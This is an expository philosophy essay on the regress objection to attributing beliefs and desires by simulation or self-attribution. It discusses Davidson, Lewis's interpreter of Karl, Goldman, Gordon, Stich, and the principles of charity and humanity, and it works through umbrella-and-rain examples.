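# The regress objection to attributing beliefs and desires by simulation or self-attribution

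## The task of interpretation and the charge of regress

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means from evidence that does not already mention their beliefs, wants or meanings. Philosophers use it as a thought experiment. If an interpreter could succeed with only such evidence, her procedure would show what the evidence for a mind consists of. One obvious procedure is for her to use her own mind as a model of the other person's, asking what she would believe or want in their place. The regress objection is that she must then find out what she herself believes and wants, and if she does that in the same way, she can never begin.

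An *attitude* is a mental state directed at a proposition, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to stay dry. To *attribute* an attitude is to judge that someone has it, and to *self-attribute* an attitude is to judge that you have it yourself. The *interpreter* is the person who attributes attitudes, and the *target* is the person or system she attributes them to.

### The field interpreter and Karl

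The scenario goes back to W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist among speakers of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist tentatively translates this as "Lo, a rabbit" because that is what she would say in the speaker's position. In 1973 Quine's student Donald Davidson adapted the exercise from translation to interpretation. His interpreter wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the speaker's language is true. The only psychological information Davidson allows her is that the speaker holds a certain sentence true on a certain occasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example in which she notes that he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby.

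A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what he believes. Davidson called this a "vector of two forces", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* recounts. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but she starts with neither. Suppose the speaker calls emeralds "blue". He may mean green by the word and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them, and Davidson thought that nothing in the world settles which. He therefore claimed in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that a theory must interpret a speaker's utterances and specify some of his beliefs simultaneously. The interpreter begins by imagining herself in the speaker's position, asking what she would believe there, and assuming that he believes it too. This is a use of the principle of charity, the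 rule that interpreters should treat a target as largely right and rational by their own standards. With the belief provisionally settled, she can infer a meaning, and later observations may lead her to revise both.

David Lewis took up the problem the next year in *Radical interpretation* (1974), with a target named Karl. Lewis gave his interpreter every fact about Karl as a physical system (P) but no psychological facts, not even which sentences Karl holds true. From P and some general principles about how attitudes relate to behaviour and speech, the interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires as we would state them in our language (Ao), the same beliefs and desires as he would state them in his (Ak), and the meanings of his sentences (M). Lewis gave more weight to desire than Davidson had, and he wanted to settle beliefs and desires before turning to meanings.

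Suppose Karl takes an umbrella from the stand by his front door and says "Es regnet" as he does so. The natural reading is that he believes it is raining, wants to stay dry, and means that it is raining. But he would do and say the same if he believed that the sun was fierce, wanted shade, and used those words to mean that the sun was fierce. Or perhaps the umbrella is his neighbour's, he wants to give it back, and the words are about the neighbour. Someone who knew Karl's language could rule out most of the odd readings at once, but the radical interpreter doesn't know it yet.

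An interpreter who ignores Karl's speech and watches only his actions faces much the same difficulty. Davidson pointed to an analogy with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Let *p* be the probability that Karl gives to rain, *L* how bad he would find a soaking, and *c* the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. If he weighs these in the standard way, he takes the umbrella when *pL* > *c*. Suppose *c* is 1. A man who thinks rain very likely (*p* = 0.9) and mildly dislikes getting wet (*L* = 2) takes the umbrella, because *pL* is 1.8. A man who thinks rain unlikely (*p* = 0.1) but dreads a soaking (*L* = 20) also takes it, because *pL* is 2. The interpreter can infer something about the product of belief and desire from the act, but very little about either alone. Observing further choices narrows the range, but each of those also depends on belief and desire together.

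Most people would look out of the window, see rain, reflect that they would want to stay dry themselves, and readily conclude that Karl is an ordinary man avoiding the rain. The objection concerns what they assume in reaching that conclusion.

### Simulation and theory-theory

Whereas Davidson and Lewis asked what an idealised interpreter could work out, Alvin Goldman, in *Interpretation psychologized* (1989), asked how ordinary interpreters reach their judgements, and complained that philosophers had paid too little attention to the psychology involved. He became a leading defender of the simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal had introduced in separate papers in 1986. To *simulate* a target is to attribute attitudes by running one's own reasoning on the target's situation, or on pretended versions of the target's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology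 as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who imagines sitting on the other side of the board, feeds her opponent's goals and beliefs into her own decision-making, and attributes the resulting move to the opponent. Nichols, Stich and colleagues (1996), in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, describe this as taking the decision-making system "off line", so that it reaches a decision on pretend inputs. To explain Karl's action, the interpreter runs the procedure in reverse, trying out pretend beliefs and desires until some combination leads her, in imagination, to reach for the umbrella.

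*Theory-theory* is the view that we attribute attitudes by applying a body of knowledge, often tacit, about how minds work. Carruthers defends it in *Simulation and Self-knowledge* and gives examples of this knowledge, such as the rough principle that people who want a certain result, and think that something they can do would lead to it, will normally decide to do that thing. An interpreter can apply this principle to Karl, with staying dry as the result and carrying an umbrella as the action, without asking what she would do at his door. Carruthers leaves room for simulation in the details. Anyone who believes that a brick is cubic will be surprised if it looks oblong from the other side, but it is hard to believe that people have learnt a theory containing a clause like that for every concept. An interpreter can more easily use her own grasp of *cubic* to work out what she would expect.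 The two camps can therefore agree that people simulate while disagreeing about whether simulation or theory is the basis for attributing attitudes.

### The argument

The regress objection has no single canonical statement, and its parts come from separate debates. A reconstruction needs two premises:

(1) To attribute an attitude to someone else, an interpreter must first attribute an attitude to herself.

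(2) Self-attribution uses the same method as attribution to others, and so it too needs an earlier self-attribution.

It follows that no attribution can be the first.

Carruthers comes close to stating (1) when he describes the simulation theory of Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris. Their interpreter pretends to have certain beliefs and desires and lets a pretend intention result. Carruthers argues that this can tell her something about Karl only if she can recognise the states in her own case, "or at least the pretend versions of them". He then asks what she recognises the states *as*, which is not a regress objection. If she recognises them by their causal role, she is using a theory. If she recognises them by how they feel, he asks what it feels like to judge that today is Tuesday rather than Wednesday. Premise (2) needs support from elsewhere, and Carruthers himself thinks it implausible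 that we learn about our own states as we learn about other people's, by inference from behaviour.

Neither premise alone produces a regress. If (1) is true and (2) is false, the interpreter looks inward, finds by some special route that she wants to stay dry, and projects that desire onto Karl. This process has two steps and a definite beginning. If (1) is false and (2) is half true, in that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, she can start with herself, Karl or anyone else. She has nowhere to begin only if every attribution she makes requires an earlier one about herself.

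How much (1) demands is easy to overstate, because an interpreter can rely on her own attitudes in four increasing degrees:

- *Having.* She believes that umbrellas keep off rain. She believes it while asleep, and while thinking about something else.
- *Using.* Imagining herself at Karl's door with rain outside, she concludes "take the umbrella". The belief about umbrellas has done its work in her reasoning, but her thoughts were about rain and umbrellas, and she had no thought about her own beliefs.
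- *Self-attributing.* She judges "I want to stay dry" and infers that Karl probably does too.
- *Knowing.* Her judgement about herself is true and she has good grounds for it. She might have made the judgement without this. Perhaps she has always taken herself for someone who hates the rain, and in fact rather enjoys walking in it.

To simulate someone, an interpreter must use some of her own attitudes. Premise (1) requires more, that she attribute attitudes to herself, and the formulation on which she must *know* her own mind is stronger still. An advocate of the objection therefore has to show that using her attitudes is not enough for simulation, and this does not follow from the fact that she relies on her own mind.

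### When a regress does harm

Many infinite series are unproblematic. Every natural number has a successor, so there is no last number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares this series with the claim that every event is caused by an earlier one. That claim has a similar structure, but it requires infinitely many past events, and there is empirical reason to think that past time is finite. The objection to it therefore rests on what we know about time, not on infinity as such.

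A person has been alive for a finite time and began life without having attributed anything to anyone. If each of her attributions needs an earlier one, she has made none. This is a *vicious regress*, a series in which each step needs an earlier one of the same kind, so none can be the first.

A series of judgements can also run the other way. After judging that Karl wants to stay dry, the interpreter can judge that she believes this about Karl, then that she believes that she believes it, and so on indefinitely. This series is harmless because the judgement about Karl does not depend on any of the later ones.

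Some regresses are harder to classify as vicious or harmless. Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, without end. Each person can say where their sugar came from, yet no one is a bag short, and the sugar seems to have come from nowhere. In the parallel case of things that depend on other things for their existence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ricki Bliss's view that each member is well explained and only the existence of the whole series goes unexplained. Whether that is a failure depends on what one set out to explain. Her reply is little help if an interpreter must perform the steps one after another, because the interpreter would run out of time. It has more force if the steps are reasons, which need not be separate acts at separate moments.

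### Justification, acquisition and truth

The argument's subject therefore needs to be specified. It may concern how an interpreter *justifies* her attributions. Asked why she thinks Karl wants to stay dry, she cites a fact about herself; asked for her grounds for that, she cites another. If only reasons she can produce will justify her attributions, she needs a stopping point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, without some beliefs justified without inference she would face infinitely many infinitely long chains of reasoning. On a reliabilist view, by contrast, knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process. Carruthers, though a critic of simulation, concedes that it may be such a process. If it is, the interpreter can know what Karl wants without first defending any claim about herself.

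Evidence about children bears on a different question, how people *acquire* the concept of belief. If (1) describes the order of learning, children should get their own attitudes right before other people's. Carruthers draws this prediction from the Goldman and Harris theory and says that experiments go against it. Citing reviews from the early 1990s, he says that children who make mistakes about other people's false beliefs are just as likely to make them about their own, and that the two kinds of mistake disappear together. Bogdan (2007), in *Inside loops*, argues that the sense of one's own thoughts as being about things develops later than the same sense of other people's thoughts, and independently of it. The two accounts conflict, but on either of them (1) is false as a claim about childhood, though it could still be true of how adults justify what they say about Karl.

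The regress may not arise at all for a third question, which is what makes an attribution *true*. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, held that the best scheme for interpreting creatures of Karl's kind is "ipso facto correct". For Karl, wanting fame is being in a state to which that scheme assigns the desire for fame. Lewis compares this to a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain hardware state counts as storing a certain number because of what that state does in calculators of that model generally, even if this particular calculator is defective. On this view, Karl wanted to stay dry before anyone asked, and this would be true even if nobody had interpreted him. The regress could threaten the facts themselves only if they depended on some interpreter's attitudes. That worry applies to interpretivism, the view that a suitably placed interpreter's attributions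 fix what a target believes.

### Four ways to reply

One can resist the conclusion by denying (1) and saying that using one's attitudes is enough, as Gordon (2025) does in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*. He regrets that many defenders of simulation, and most of its critics, picture the simulator as introspecting and then inferring that the other person is similar. On his account, the interpreter starts from the world rather than from herself. If it is raining, she can say that Karl took the umbrella because it is raining, and she needs to mention beliefs only when something suggests that Karl has the facts wrong.

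If we deny (2), the simulator still looks inward, but she has a special way of doing so. This is usually taken to be introspection, a way of knowing one's own mental states that cannot be used to know anyone else's. The theory that Carruthers attributes to Goldman and Harris includes this reply, and anyone who gives it must also answer his question about what introspection recognises.

One can also change the method of interpretation. A theory-theorist applies general knowledge of minds to Karl and to herself, so she need not start from her own case to interpret him. She still has to explain where that knowledge came from. Carruthers thinks its core is innate, which would at least mean that no one had to acquire that core by first studying her own mind.

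Alternatively, one can accept the dependence but deny that it is harmful, which means dropping the word "first" from (1). Judgements about oneself and about others might support one another without either kind coming first, just as Davidson's interpreter works out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together and uses each to correct the other. The dependence is then circular, and anyone who takes this position has to explain how an interpreter can begin to make either kind of judgement.

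## Choosing a standard: the interpreter's own beliefs as the measure

Several interpretations of Karl will fit everything he says and does, so the interpreter needs a standard for choosing among them. The standards philosophers have proposed all refer to the interpreter herself. They require her to interpret Karl as right in her view, reasonable in her view, or similar to her. If she has to find out what she believes before she can apply such a standard, then premise (1) of the regress objection is true.

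Much depends on whether the interpreter only *uses* her beliefs or also *cites* them as evidence, which requires her to attribute them to herself. Suppose Karl is standing with his eyes open in what she takes to be a downpour. She can use her belief and reason, "It is raining, and he can see that, so he probably believes it." Or she can cite it and reason, "I believe that it is raining, and he is in the same position as I am, so he probably believes it too." If the rain turns out to be water from a neighbour's hose, the first argument has a false premise. The second still has true premises, because she does believe that it is raining, but one of them would be false if she were mistaken about what she believes.

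### Quine's dramatic act

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) treated reporting attitudes as a kind of acting. Someone who quotes Karl directly repeats his sounds, almost as she might report a bird call. Someone who reports him indirectly imagines herself in his state of mind and says what would be natural for her to say in it, in her own language. Quine called this "an essentially dramatic act" and thought that reports of belief and desire work in much the same way, as "quotation of one's own imagined verbal response to an imagined situation". We do this even for a mouse, inferring its state of mind from its behaviour and then putting that state into English.

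An actor can deliver a line without examining her own beliefs. When the interpreter plays the mouse and says "There is a cat", she is talking about a cat, using her English and her sense of what matters to a small animal. She does not judge "I believe that there is a cat", which would be false anyway. Quine's account therefore does not support premise (1) at this point. However, the interpreter projects herself into a state that she has already gathered from Karl's "remarks and other indications", and Quine does not explain how she chooses these pretended inputs.

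Quine had a more austere account for simple sentences about the surroundings. "He believes there is a rabbit there" means, roughly, that he would assent to some sentence that is tied for him to the same sensory stimulations as "There's a rabbit" is for us. This account does mention the interpreter, because it refers to what we are disposed to assent to, but Quine regarded such dispositions as observable. An interpreter could learn about them by watching her neighbours, or a film of herself, without attributing a belief to anyone.

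Quine did not think that projection could meet a strict standard. One performance is better or worse than another for a given purpose, and we often don't know "how much reality to hold constant" when we imagine ourselves as someone else. He concluded that a description of the ultimate structure of reality should leave attitudes out, though he kept attributing them in daily life. An interpreter who agrees with him has less to justify, because she offers a useful performance and doesn't claim to have found a further fact about whether Karl really hopes to stay dry.

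In later work Quine called this projection "empathy". According to *Deflationary Naturalism About Belief*, he came to rely on it even to explain how people learn language. To judge whether a child has used "dog" correctly, for example, a parent has to consider what the child can see. The same work reports Gary Ebbs's worry that empathy sounds too subjective for a philosopher so committed to natural science, and Eva Picardi's suggestion that research on simulation might help to explain it scientifically. If a psychological mechanism lets the parent take up the child's point of view, she can respond to what the child sees without any premise about herself.

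### Charity, humanity and a mistaken friend

Quine also advised that if a translation makes people assert something startlingly false, translators should suspect the translation before they suspect the people. Davidson extended this into his principle of charity, which Lander University divides into the principles of coherence and correspondence. The interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought (coherence) and takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world as we would in similar circumstances (correspondence). Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, emphasises that Davidson did not regard charity as optional. Without it, his interpreter could not begin to separate what Karl means from what Karl believes.

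Davidson wanted the interpreter to optimise agreement between herself and the speaker. She can do this without listing her own beliefs, which would take a great deal of self-attribution. She takes the sentences Karl holds true, translates them, and checks the translations against the sky, the street and the umbrella stand. If one way of translating them makes nine out of ten true and another makes four, she prefers the first. Because she did the checking, the beliefs she attributes to Karl mostly agree with hers, but she never had to consult her own beliefs as such.

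Richard Grandy proposed a different standard in 1973, the principle of humanity. An interpreter who follows it assumes that Karl's beliefs, desires and circumstances are connected in the way her own are. MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* quotes Daniel Dennett's formulation, in which she attributes the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". The two principles usually lead to the same attributions, because people in ordinary circumstances are usually right, but they can lead to different ones when circumstances mislead someone.

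Suppose Karl has looked out on ten mornings, seen rain and said "Es regnet". The street was wet each time, so the words might mean that it is raining or that the street is wet. On the eleventh morning, before he has looked outside, a reliable friend tells him that it is raining. The friend is wrong. The sky is clear, and the street is wet because a cleaning lorry has just washed it. Karl says "Es regnet" and picks up his umbrella. The interpreter knows all this and has already worked out what the friend's message meant.

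If charity means only maximising the number of true beliefs, it favours the wet-street reading, which makes Karl right on all eleven mornings, over the rain reading, which makes him right on ten. Humanity favours the rain reading because most people would believe a reliable friend about the weather, and because a man who thinks it is raining has a reason to carry an umbrella, whereas a wet street under a clear sky gives him none.

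On the twelfth morning, the lorry has been round again. Nobody has told Karl anything, and he is looking straight at the wet street. The interpreter asks "Es regnet?" and he shakes his head, which she already knows means "no".

| Reading of "Es regnet" | Ten rainy mornings | Friend's false report | Washed street, no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The street is wet | Right | Right | Wrong |

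Each reading now gives Karl one error in twelve, so we can't choose between them by counting errors. On the rain reading he made a mistake that almost anyone would have made in his place, but on the wet-street reading he looks at a wet street and denies that it is wet.

Davidson could accept the rain reading, since one understandable error in twelve leaves Karl largely right. Siantonas (2023), who surveys principles of charity from the 1950s onwards, concludes that a plausible one should interpret people as believing *well*, which need not mean believing truly, and finds that even Davidson recognised something of this. Siantonas also discusses Timothy Williamson's proposal that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person *knows* the most. For Williamson, a person knows something only if he could not easily have been wrong about it. By this standard, the rain reading gives Karl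 knowledge on eleven mornings and the other reading on ten. Neither gives him knowledge on the eleventh morning, because his belief is false on the rain reading and true only because of the lorry on the other. On the twelfth, only the rain reading does. Siantonas would go further and choose the interpretation on which Karl is best disposed to know, and trusting reliable friends is a good disposition even on a day when it fails to give him knowledge.

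Dennett's wording of humanity favours the regress objection more than anything in charity does, because it makes the interpreter's question one about herself. She could answer by predicting her own behaviour, citing a fact about her attitudes: "I believe what reliable friends tell me, so I would believe this, so Karl does." But she could also set aside what she can see from the window, suppose that she has only the friend's word to go on, conclude that it is raining, and attribute that conclusion to Karl. She would then be using her trust in friends without mentioning it.

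These methods can give different answers. An interpreter might pride herself on believing nothing she hasn't checked, but in fact believe her friends all the time. If she predicts her own behaviour, she will say that Karl doubts the report. If she reasons from the friend's word, she will probably get him right. For this interpreter, citing her attitudes is worse than using them because it adds a false belief about herself to the evidence.

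She can also leave herself out and say that a reliable friend's word is a good reason to believe something. Siantonas describes a standard of this kind, which Robert Williams developed from Lewis's work. On Williams's view, the correct interpretation of Karl is the one that makes his actions most rational given his experiences. To apply this standard, the interpreter needs a view about what is rational, which she can hold without having any opinion about her own mind.

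### Stich's comparison with the speaker

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stephen Stich (1983) gave the interpreter a larger role in his account of what people mean when they say that someone believes something. When an interpreter says "Karl believes that it is raining", according to Stich, she is saying that Karl is in a state similar to the one that would typically produce her own utterance of "It is raining". The comparison with herself is therefore part of what she says about Karl, as well as part of her method for finding out what he believes.

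Stich took the grammar from Davidson. *Indirect discourse and quotation* (2022) explains that Davidson paraphrased "Galileo said that the earth moves" as "Galileo said that. The earth moves." The word "that" points to the next utterance. Stich compared this to saying "the boy went like that" and making a rude gesture. The interpreter performs a short skit, saying "It is raining" without asserting it, to indicate a state of mind.

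Stich speaks of similarity because he thinks sameness of belief comes in degrees. In one of his examples, Mrs T gradually loses her memory until she has almost no other beliefs related to her belief that President McKinley was assassinated. Most of us become reluctant to say she still believes it. Stich then imagines telling her that her husband is receiving electric shocks, and that a red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Now it seems natural to say she does believe it, because the story draws attention to what the state makes her do. For Stich, similarity can depend on a state's causes and effects, on the beliefs surrounding it, or on what the person's words refer to, and the context determines which matters most.

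This account looks more exposed to the regress than charity or humanity, because it seems to make both premises of the objection part of the meaning of "believes". On a reconstruction of the objection, the interpreter must compare Karl's state with her own to judge that he believes it is raining, so she must know which state hers is. Stich says that "believes" has a single ordinary meaning, so his analysis should apply to "I believe" as well. To identify her own state as the belief that it is raining, she must therefore judge that it is similar to the state behind her own "It is raining", which is the state she was trying to identify.

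Stich avoids a related circularity. If the relevant utterance had to be *sincere*, he would have to explain sincerity, and a sincere utterance of "It is raining" seems to be one caused by the belief that it is raining. He appeals instead to a typical pattern of causes behind most assertions. In everyday thinking, people assume this pattern exists without being able to describe it.

This suggests a reply to the regress, since the interpreter can use an utterance to indicate a state without having to classify it. A customer can hold out her arm and ask a tailor for a sleeve "as long as this one" without knowing its length in inches. Similarly, when the interpreter says "It is raining", she means whichever state typically produces that utterance.

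Pointing can be ambiguous. Someone who points at a rabbit also points at its ear, and an utterance likewise has more than one belief among its causes. Stich might say "Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta" because he believes it and because he believes that somebody has just asked him. He answers that only one belief will normally be present every time people make the same assertion, and that this is the belief the speaker indicates. He admits that this rule goes beyond common sense, but the speaker doesn't have to apply it. If the rule correctly describes how the causes work, it determines which state she has indicated, much as the length of her arm determines what she has asked the tailor for.

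The reply is most convincing when the interpreter disagrees with Karl. On the morning of the friend's mistake, she says that Karl believes it is raining, but she doesn't believe it herself. She therefore has no belief behind the words "It is raining" to look for. Stich's account requires only the state that *would* lie behind them if she said them in the typical way. She may have to know something about that state, but she doesn't have to attribute to herself a belief that she actually has.

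She still needs a reason to think that Karl's state is similar. She can't compare two beliefs directly, as the tailor can compare two sleeves, but she can compare their effects. Supposing that it is raining, she concludes that an umbrella would be useful, and Karl picks one up. Using her reasoning may be enough here, provided that she can apply the result to Karl without first identifying it as her own state. Comparing the surrounding beliefs sometimes requires more. If she wonders whether her idea of rain matches that of someone who thinks that a god sends it, she may have to ask what else she believes about rain, and then she is citing her own beliefs. The pointing reply therefore shows that she can *say* what Karl believes without self-attribution, but not that she can always justify what she says without it.

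### Strange targets and differing verdicts

An interpreter can sometimes discover that her standard is bad by applying it to people very unlike herself. Stich's example is a report that the Nuer people of East Africa believe a sacrificial cucumber is an ox. On his account, to understand this report she has to imagine sincerely asserting that a cucumber is an ox. She may imagine that she has lost her reason, or that most of her other beliefs have changed to make room for this one. Either way, she is imagining someone so different from herself that she has reason to doubt whether any English sentence captures what that person believes. Anthropologists get around the problem by keeping the local words and explaining at length how people use them.

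Davidson drew a stronger conclusion from such cases. He argued that if we can't translate what people say or assign any content to their beliefs, we have no grounds for thinking that they have beliefs at all. Stich describes an opposing argument about a line of people, each of whom thinks very much as their neighbour does, with the interpreter at one end and someone she can't understand at the other. It is hard to see where along the line belief could stop. The person at the far end might get on in the world better than she does, as our own descendants may. If a standard assigns no beliefs to a target that copes this well, the standard is probably at fault. Stich also reports John Haugeland's related argument that computer programs that answer questions about a text don't understand it, because they have no concern for who they are.

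Strict charity also has trouble with people who reason badly. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, in *Rationality and Charity*, argue that the stronger versions of the principle make human behaviour harder to understand and to improve. An interpreter who may never call a person irrational has to explain away every mistake as a mistranslation. Thagard and Nisbett prefer a moderate charity that lets the interpreter judge someone irrational when the evidence supports it.

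Disagreement between interpreters can also be a warning, depending on its source. Suppose one interpreter sees rain outside Karl's window and another, equally charitable, takes it for spray from a hose. They will attribute different beliefs to him, but they can settle the matter by going outside. Now suppose one interpreter trusts her friends and the other trusts nobody. When each applies the principle of humanity to Karl on the morning of the false report, they disagree about whether he believed it, even though they agree on all the facts about his circumstances. If nothing further about Karl could show which of them was right, the beliefs attributed to him under the principle would depend as much on the interpreters as on him.

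On Stich's account, some of this variation is unavoidable. In *Reply to Egan*, he accepts that his account makes attributions vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer, since they depend partly on how similar the observer's beliefs are to the target's. He meant to describe common sense, including any defects, and he concluded in 1983 that the ordinary notion of belief has no place in a mature cognitive science. Quine had reached much the same view by way of projection. Anyone who hopes there is a single right answer about Karl therefore has a reason to prefer a standard that refers to truth, knowledge or good reasons.

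The suspicious interpreter could keep the principle of humanity and correct for her own peculiarity by reasoning, "I trust nobody, but Karl is probably more like other people." This requires her to cite a fact about her own attitudes. She could discover that fact without looking inward, by noticing that other interpreters keep disagreeing with her about who believes what, but only after she and they have already attributed some beliefs.

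## Setting up a simulation: which beliefs and desires to put in

An interpreter can use a standard such as charity or humanity to choose between finished interpretations of Karl, but she also needs a way to produce them. One way is simulation, in which she runs her own decision-making on pretend beliefs and desires and attributes the result to him. How she chooses those beliefs and desires is a separate question from whether she must recognise the result as a state of her own.

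The choice of beliefs and desires matters because good reasoning can't make up for wrong inputs. If Karl wants shade and someone simulating him puts in a desire to stay dry, she will get the wrong answer even if her mind works exactly like his. So she seems to need to know some of what Karl believes and wants before she can simulate him. If she learned this from an earlier simulation, she needed inputs for that one too, and this problem is called the *input regress*.

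The input regress differs from the objection set out at the start because each step requires an earlier attribution to Karl, whereas premise (1) requires an attribution to the interpreter herself. The original objection also applies here if she can stop the input regress only by finding out what she herself believes and wants, and then attributing those attitudes to him.

### Where Goldman stops the series

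Goldman considers the problem in *Interpretation psychologized* (in Bermúdez's anthology *Philosophy of Psychology*, 2006) and credits Stephen Schiffer with pointing it out. He answers briefly that the series "presumably stops at perceptual cases, and at basic likings or cravings". The interpreter infers from what Karl is facing that he has the experiences and beliefs she would have in his situation. She also assumes, until she learns otherwise, that he likes what she likes, such as food, love and warmth. She can then work out his plans and expectations from these attitudes.

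Goldman's wording suggests premise (1), as if the interpreter first noted that she likes warmth and then inferred that Karl does. But later in the essay he denies that she needs a premise about their similarity. People see a partly hidden figure as a single object when its visible parts line up. In doing so, they follow a rule about continuity that they don't believe and that most have never heard of. Goldman thinks interpreters follow the rule "Other people are psychologically like me" in the same way. He adds that a reliabilist could count the resulting attributions as justified if the routine is generally reliable.

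The same reply can cover basic likings, although Goldman doesn't spell this out. An interpreter who imagines rain, a door and an umbrella needn't add a desire for warmth. She already has one, and it will affect her decision unless she suspends it. Her likings enter the simulation by default, so she uses them without attributing them to herself.

Her beliefs can enter in the same way. Nichols and colleagues describe an example from Paul Harris in which someone has to predict what Bill Clinton would say is the capital of California. Without putting in any pretend belief, she works out what the capital is and expects Clinton to give the same answer, because she supposes he knows at least as much about state capitals as she does.

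As his "presumably" indicates, Goldman is offering a conjecture about how people begin, and his starting points cover only what a target can perceive and what nearly everyone likes. Even so, the conjecture is enough to show that the input regress can end without self-attribution.

### Six explanations for one umbrella

To explain something Karl has already done, the interpreter has to work backwards. Goldman's example is a surprising chess move. The interpreter thinks of a strategy that might explain the move and then runs two simulations. In one, she checks whether she would have arrived at that strategy from what her opponent presumably believed and wanted beforehand. In the other, she checks whether the strategy would have led her to make that move. Philosophers often call this method *generate-and-test*.

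Suppose she considers two beliefs that Karl might have as he leaves the house (that it is raining, and that the sun is hot) and three desires (to stay dry, to have shade, and to return the umbrella to a friend). She tries each belief with each desire, pretending that nothing else matters to him.

| Pretend desire | With the belief that it is raining | With the belief that the sun is hot |
|---|---|---|
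| To stay dry | Takes the umbrella | Leaves it |
| To have shade | Leaves it | Takes the umbrella |
| To return it to a friend | Takes the umbrella | Takes the umbrella |

Four of the six pairs lead to what Karl did. She has used her decision-making to rule out the other two, but she can't use it to choose among these four, because it gives the same result for each.

Goldman's other check rules out one of the beliefs. Karl has just looked out at the rain, and she would not come to believe from that view that the sun was hot. That leaves two pairs, in which he believes it is raining and wants either to stay dry or to return the umbrella. She can't tell which he wants from the view, or from the default assumption that he dislikes getting wet, since he might dislike it and be returning the umbrella as well.

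In practice, she will probably stop at the first pair that works. If she sees rain and dislikes getting wet, she will first try the belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry. Someone who lent out an umbrella last week might start with the pair about the friend and stop there. Both would have simulated Karl correctly, and they would disagree only because they tried the pairs in a different order. An interpreter's attitudes and recent experience can set that order without her thinking about them. So she doesn't need self-attribution to pick an explanation, but she may need something more to justify picking it.

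Further observation would help. If Karl walks to a friend's house and hands over the umbrella, the interpreter can be fairly sure that he wanted to return it. But when she tests this by simulation, she has to put in more attitudes, such as a belief about where the friend lives. She could also judge which pair was more probable to begin with, but she can't get those probabilities from the simulations in the table.

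Real cases involve far more possibilities. If Karl may have or lack each of ten candidate beliefs and ten candidate desires, there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Nobody tries them all, so something must narrow the list before testing begins.

Goldman thinks that shared human ways of classifying things largely guide the choice of which beliefs and desires to put into a simulation. Lewis had worried about perverse interpretations, such as one that gives a person a basic desire for long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis proposed to exclude them by favouring properties that are natural regardless of what humans think of them. Goldman objects that a mass of molecules is a more natural kind of thing than a table, yet we would sooner attribute beliefs about tables to someone who knows no science. He thinks attribution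 depends instead on which categories come easily to people. He cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people favour categories in the middle of a hierarchy, such as *dog*, over *poodle* or *physical object*.

An interpreter who classifies things as Karl does will never consider that he wants to stay dry only in even-numbered weeks. She doesn't have to know anything about her habits of classification, since they work by limiting what occurs to her. They would limit her just as much with a target whose habits were different, and she might not realise what she was leaving out. Goldman observed in 1989 that nobody had produced a plausible interpretation of what dolphins communicate, despite their apparent intelligence.

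Jane Heal makes a narrower claim for simulation, which avoids much of this difficulty. She limits it to *co-cognition*, which is thinking about the same subject matter as the target. An example from Nichols and colleagues fits this well. Sven believes that all Italians like pasta, and someone tells him that Maria is Italian. We can predict what he will say if asked whether Maria likes pasta by thinking about Italians and pasta and drawing the conclusion ourselves. The example supplies Sven's starting beliefs, so we only have to work out what follows from them. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, Stich and Nichols call Heal's thesis "vague and contentious". However, the restriction does protect it from the input regress, because we can discover a target's attitudes in some other way and use our own thinking only to work out what follows from them.

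### Adjusting for differences

The defaults are least reliable when the target is unlike the interpreter. A chess novice who simulates a master must put in the master's goals and his beliefs about the board, and also imagine having his skill. It is hard to see how she could imagine having that skill while remaining a novice. Goldman accepts that people often lack the information to adjust accurately. He also allows them to correct a simulation with ordinary facts about individuals, for example that Jones always greets people with a smile and Brown with a grunt.

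The philosopher Paul Churchland supported this objection with harder cases. People who have been deaf or blind from birth can understand people who hear and see, and those who have never felt profound grief can understand the bereaved. Goldman replies that interpreters extrapolate from their own case using what they have learned about others. This concedes a lot, because the more the target differs from the interpreter, the more she relies on this information and the less on her own mind.

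Young children often fail to adjust at all. In an experiment that Goldman describes, Wimmer and Perner (1983) showed children a character who put an object in one place and then went away. While he was gone, someone moved the object. The children had to say where he would look for it when he returned. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. These figures are compatible with both simulation theory and theory-theory. A simulation theorist can say that the youngest children put in their own view of the situation and did not adjust it. A theory-theorist can say, as *Deflationary Naturalism About Belief* explains, that they have a primitive theory on which the mind copies whatever is real.

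Gordon's reply to the problem of adjustment begins with a case that needs no adjustment. Two friends are hiking up a mountain trail when one shouts "Go back!" and runs. The other follows, looks over his shoulder for something frightening, and sees a grizzly bear. He understands why his friend ran. Gordon calls this "total projection" because the hiker uses everything he knows and wants, unchanged, to understand his friend.

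When total projection fails, the hiker adjusts it. If the bear is heading for his friend but away from him, he imagines how it looks from where his friend is. If his friend is short-sighted and so keeps walking towards the bear, the hiker imagines seeing only a blur. If his friend runs from a harmless Newfoundland dog, the hiker imagines that the dog is a dangerous breed, or that it looks like a grizzly.

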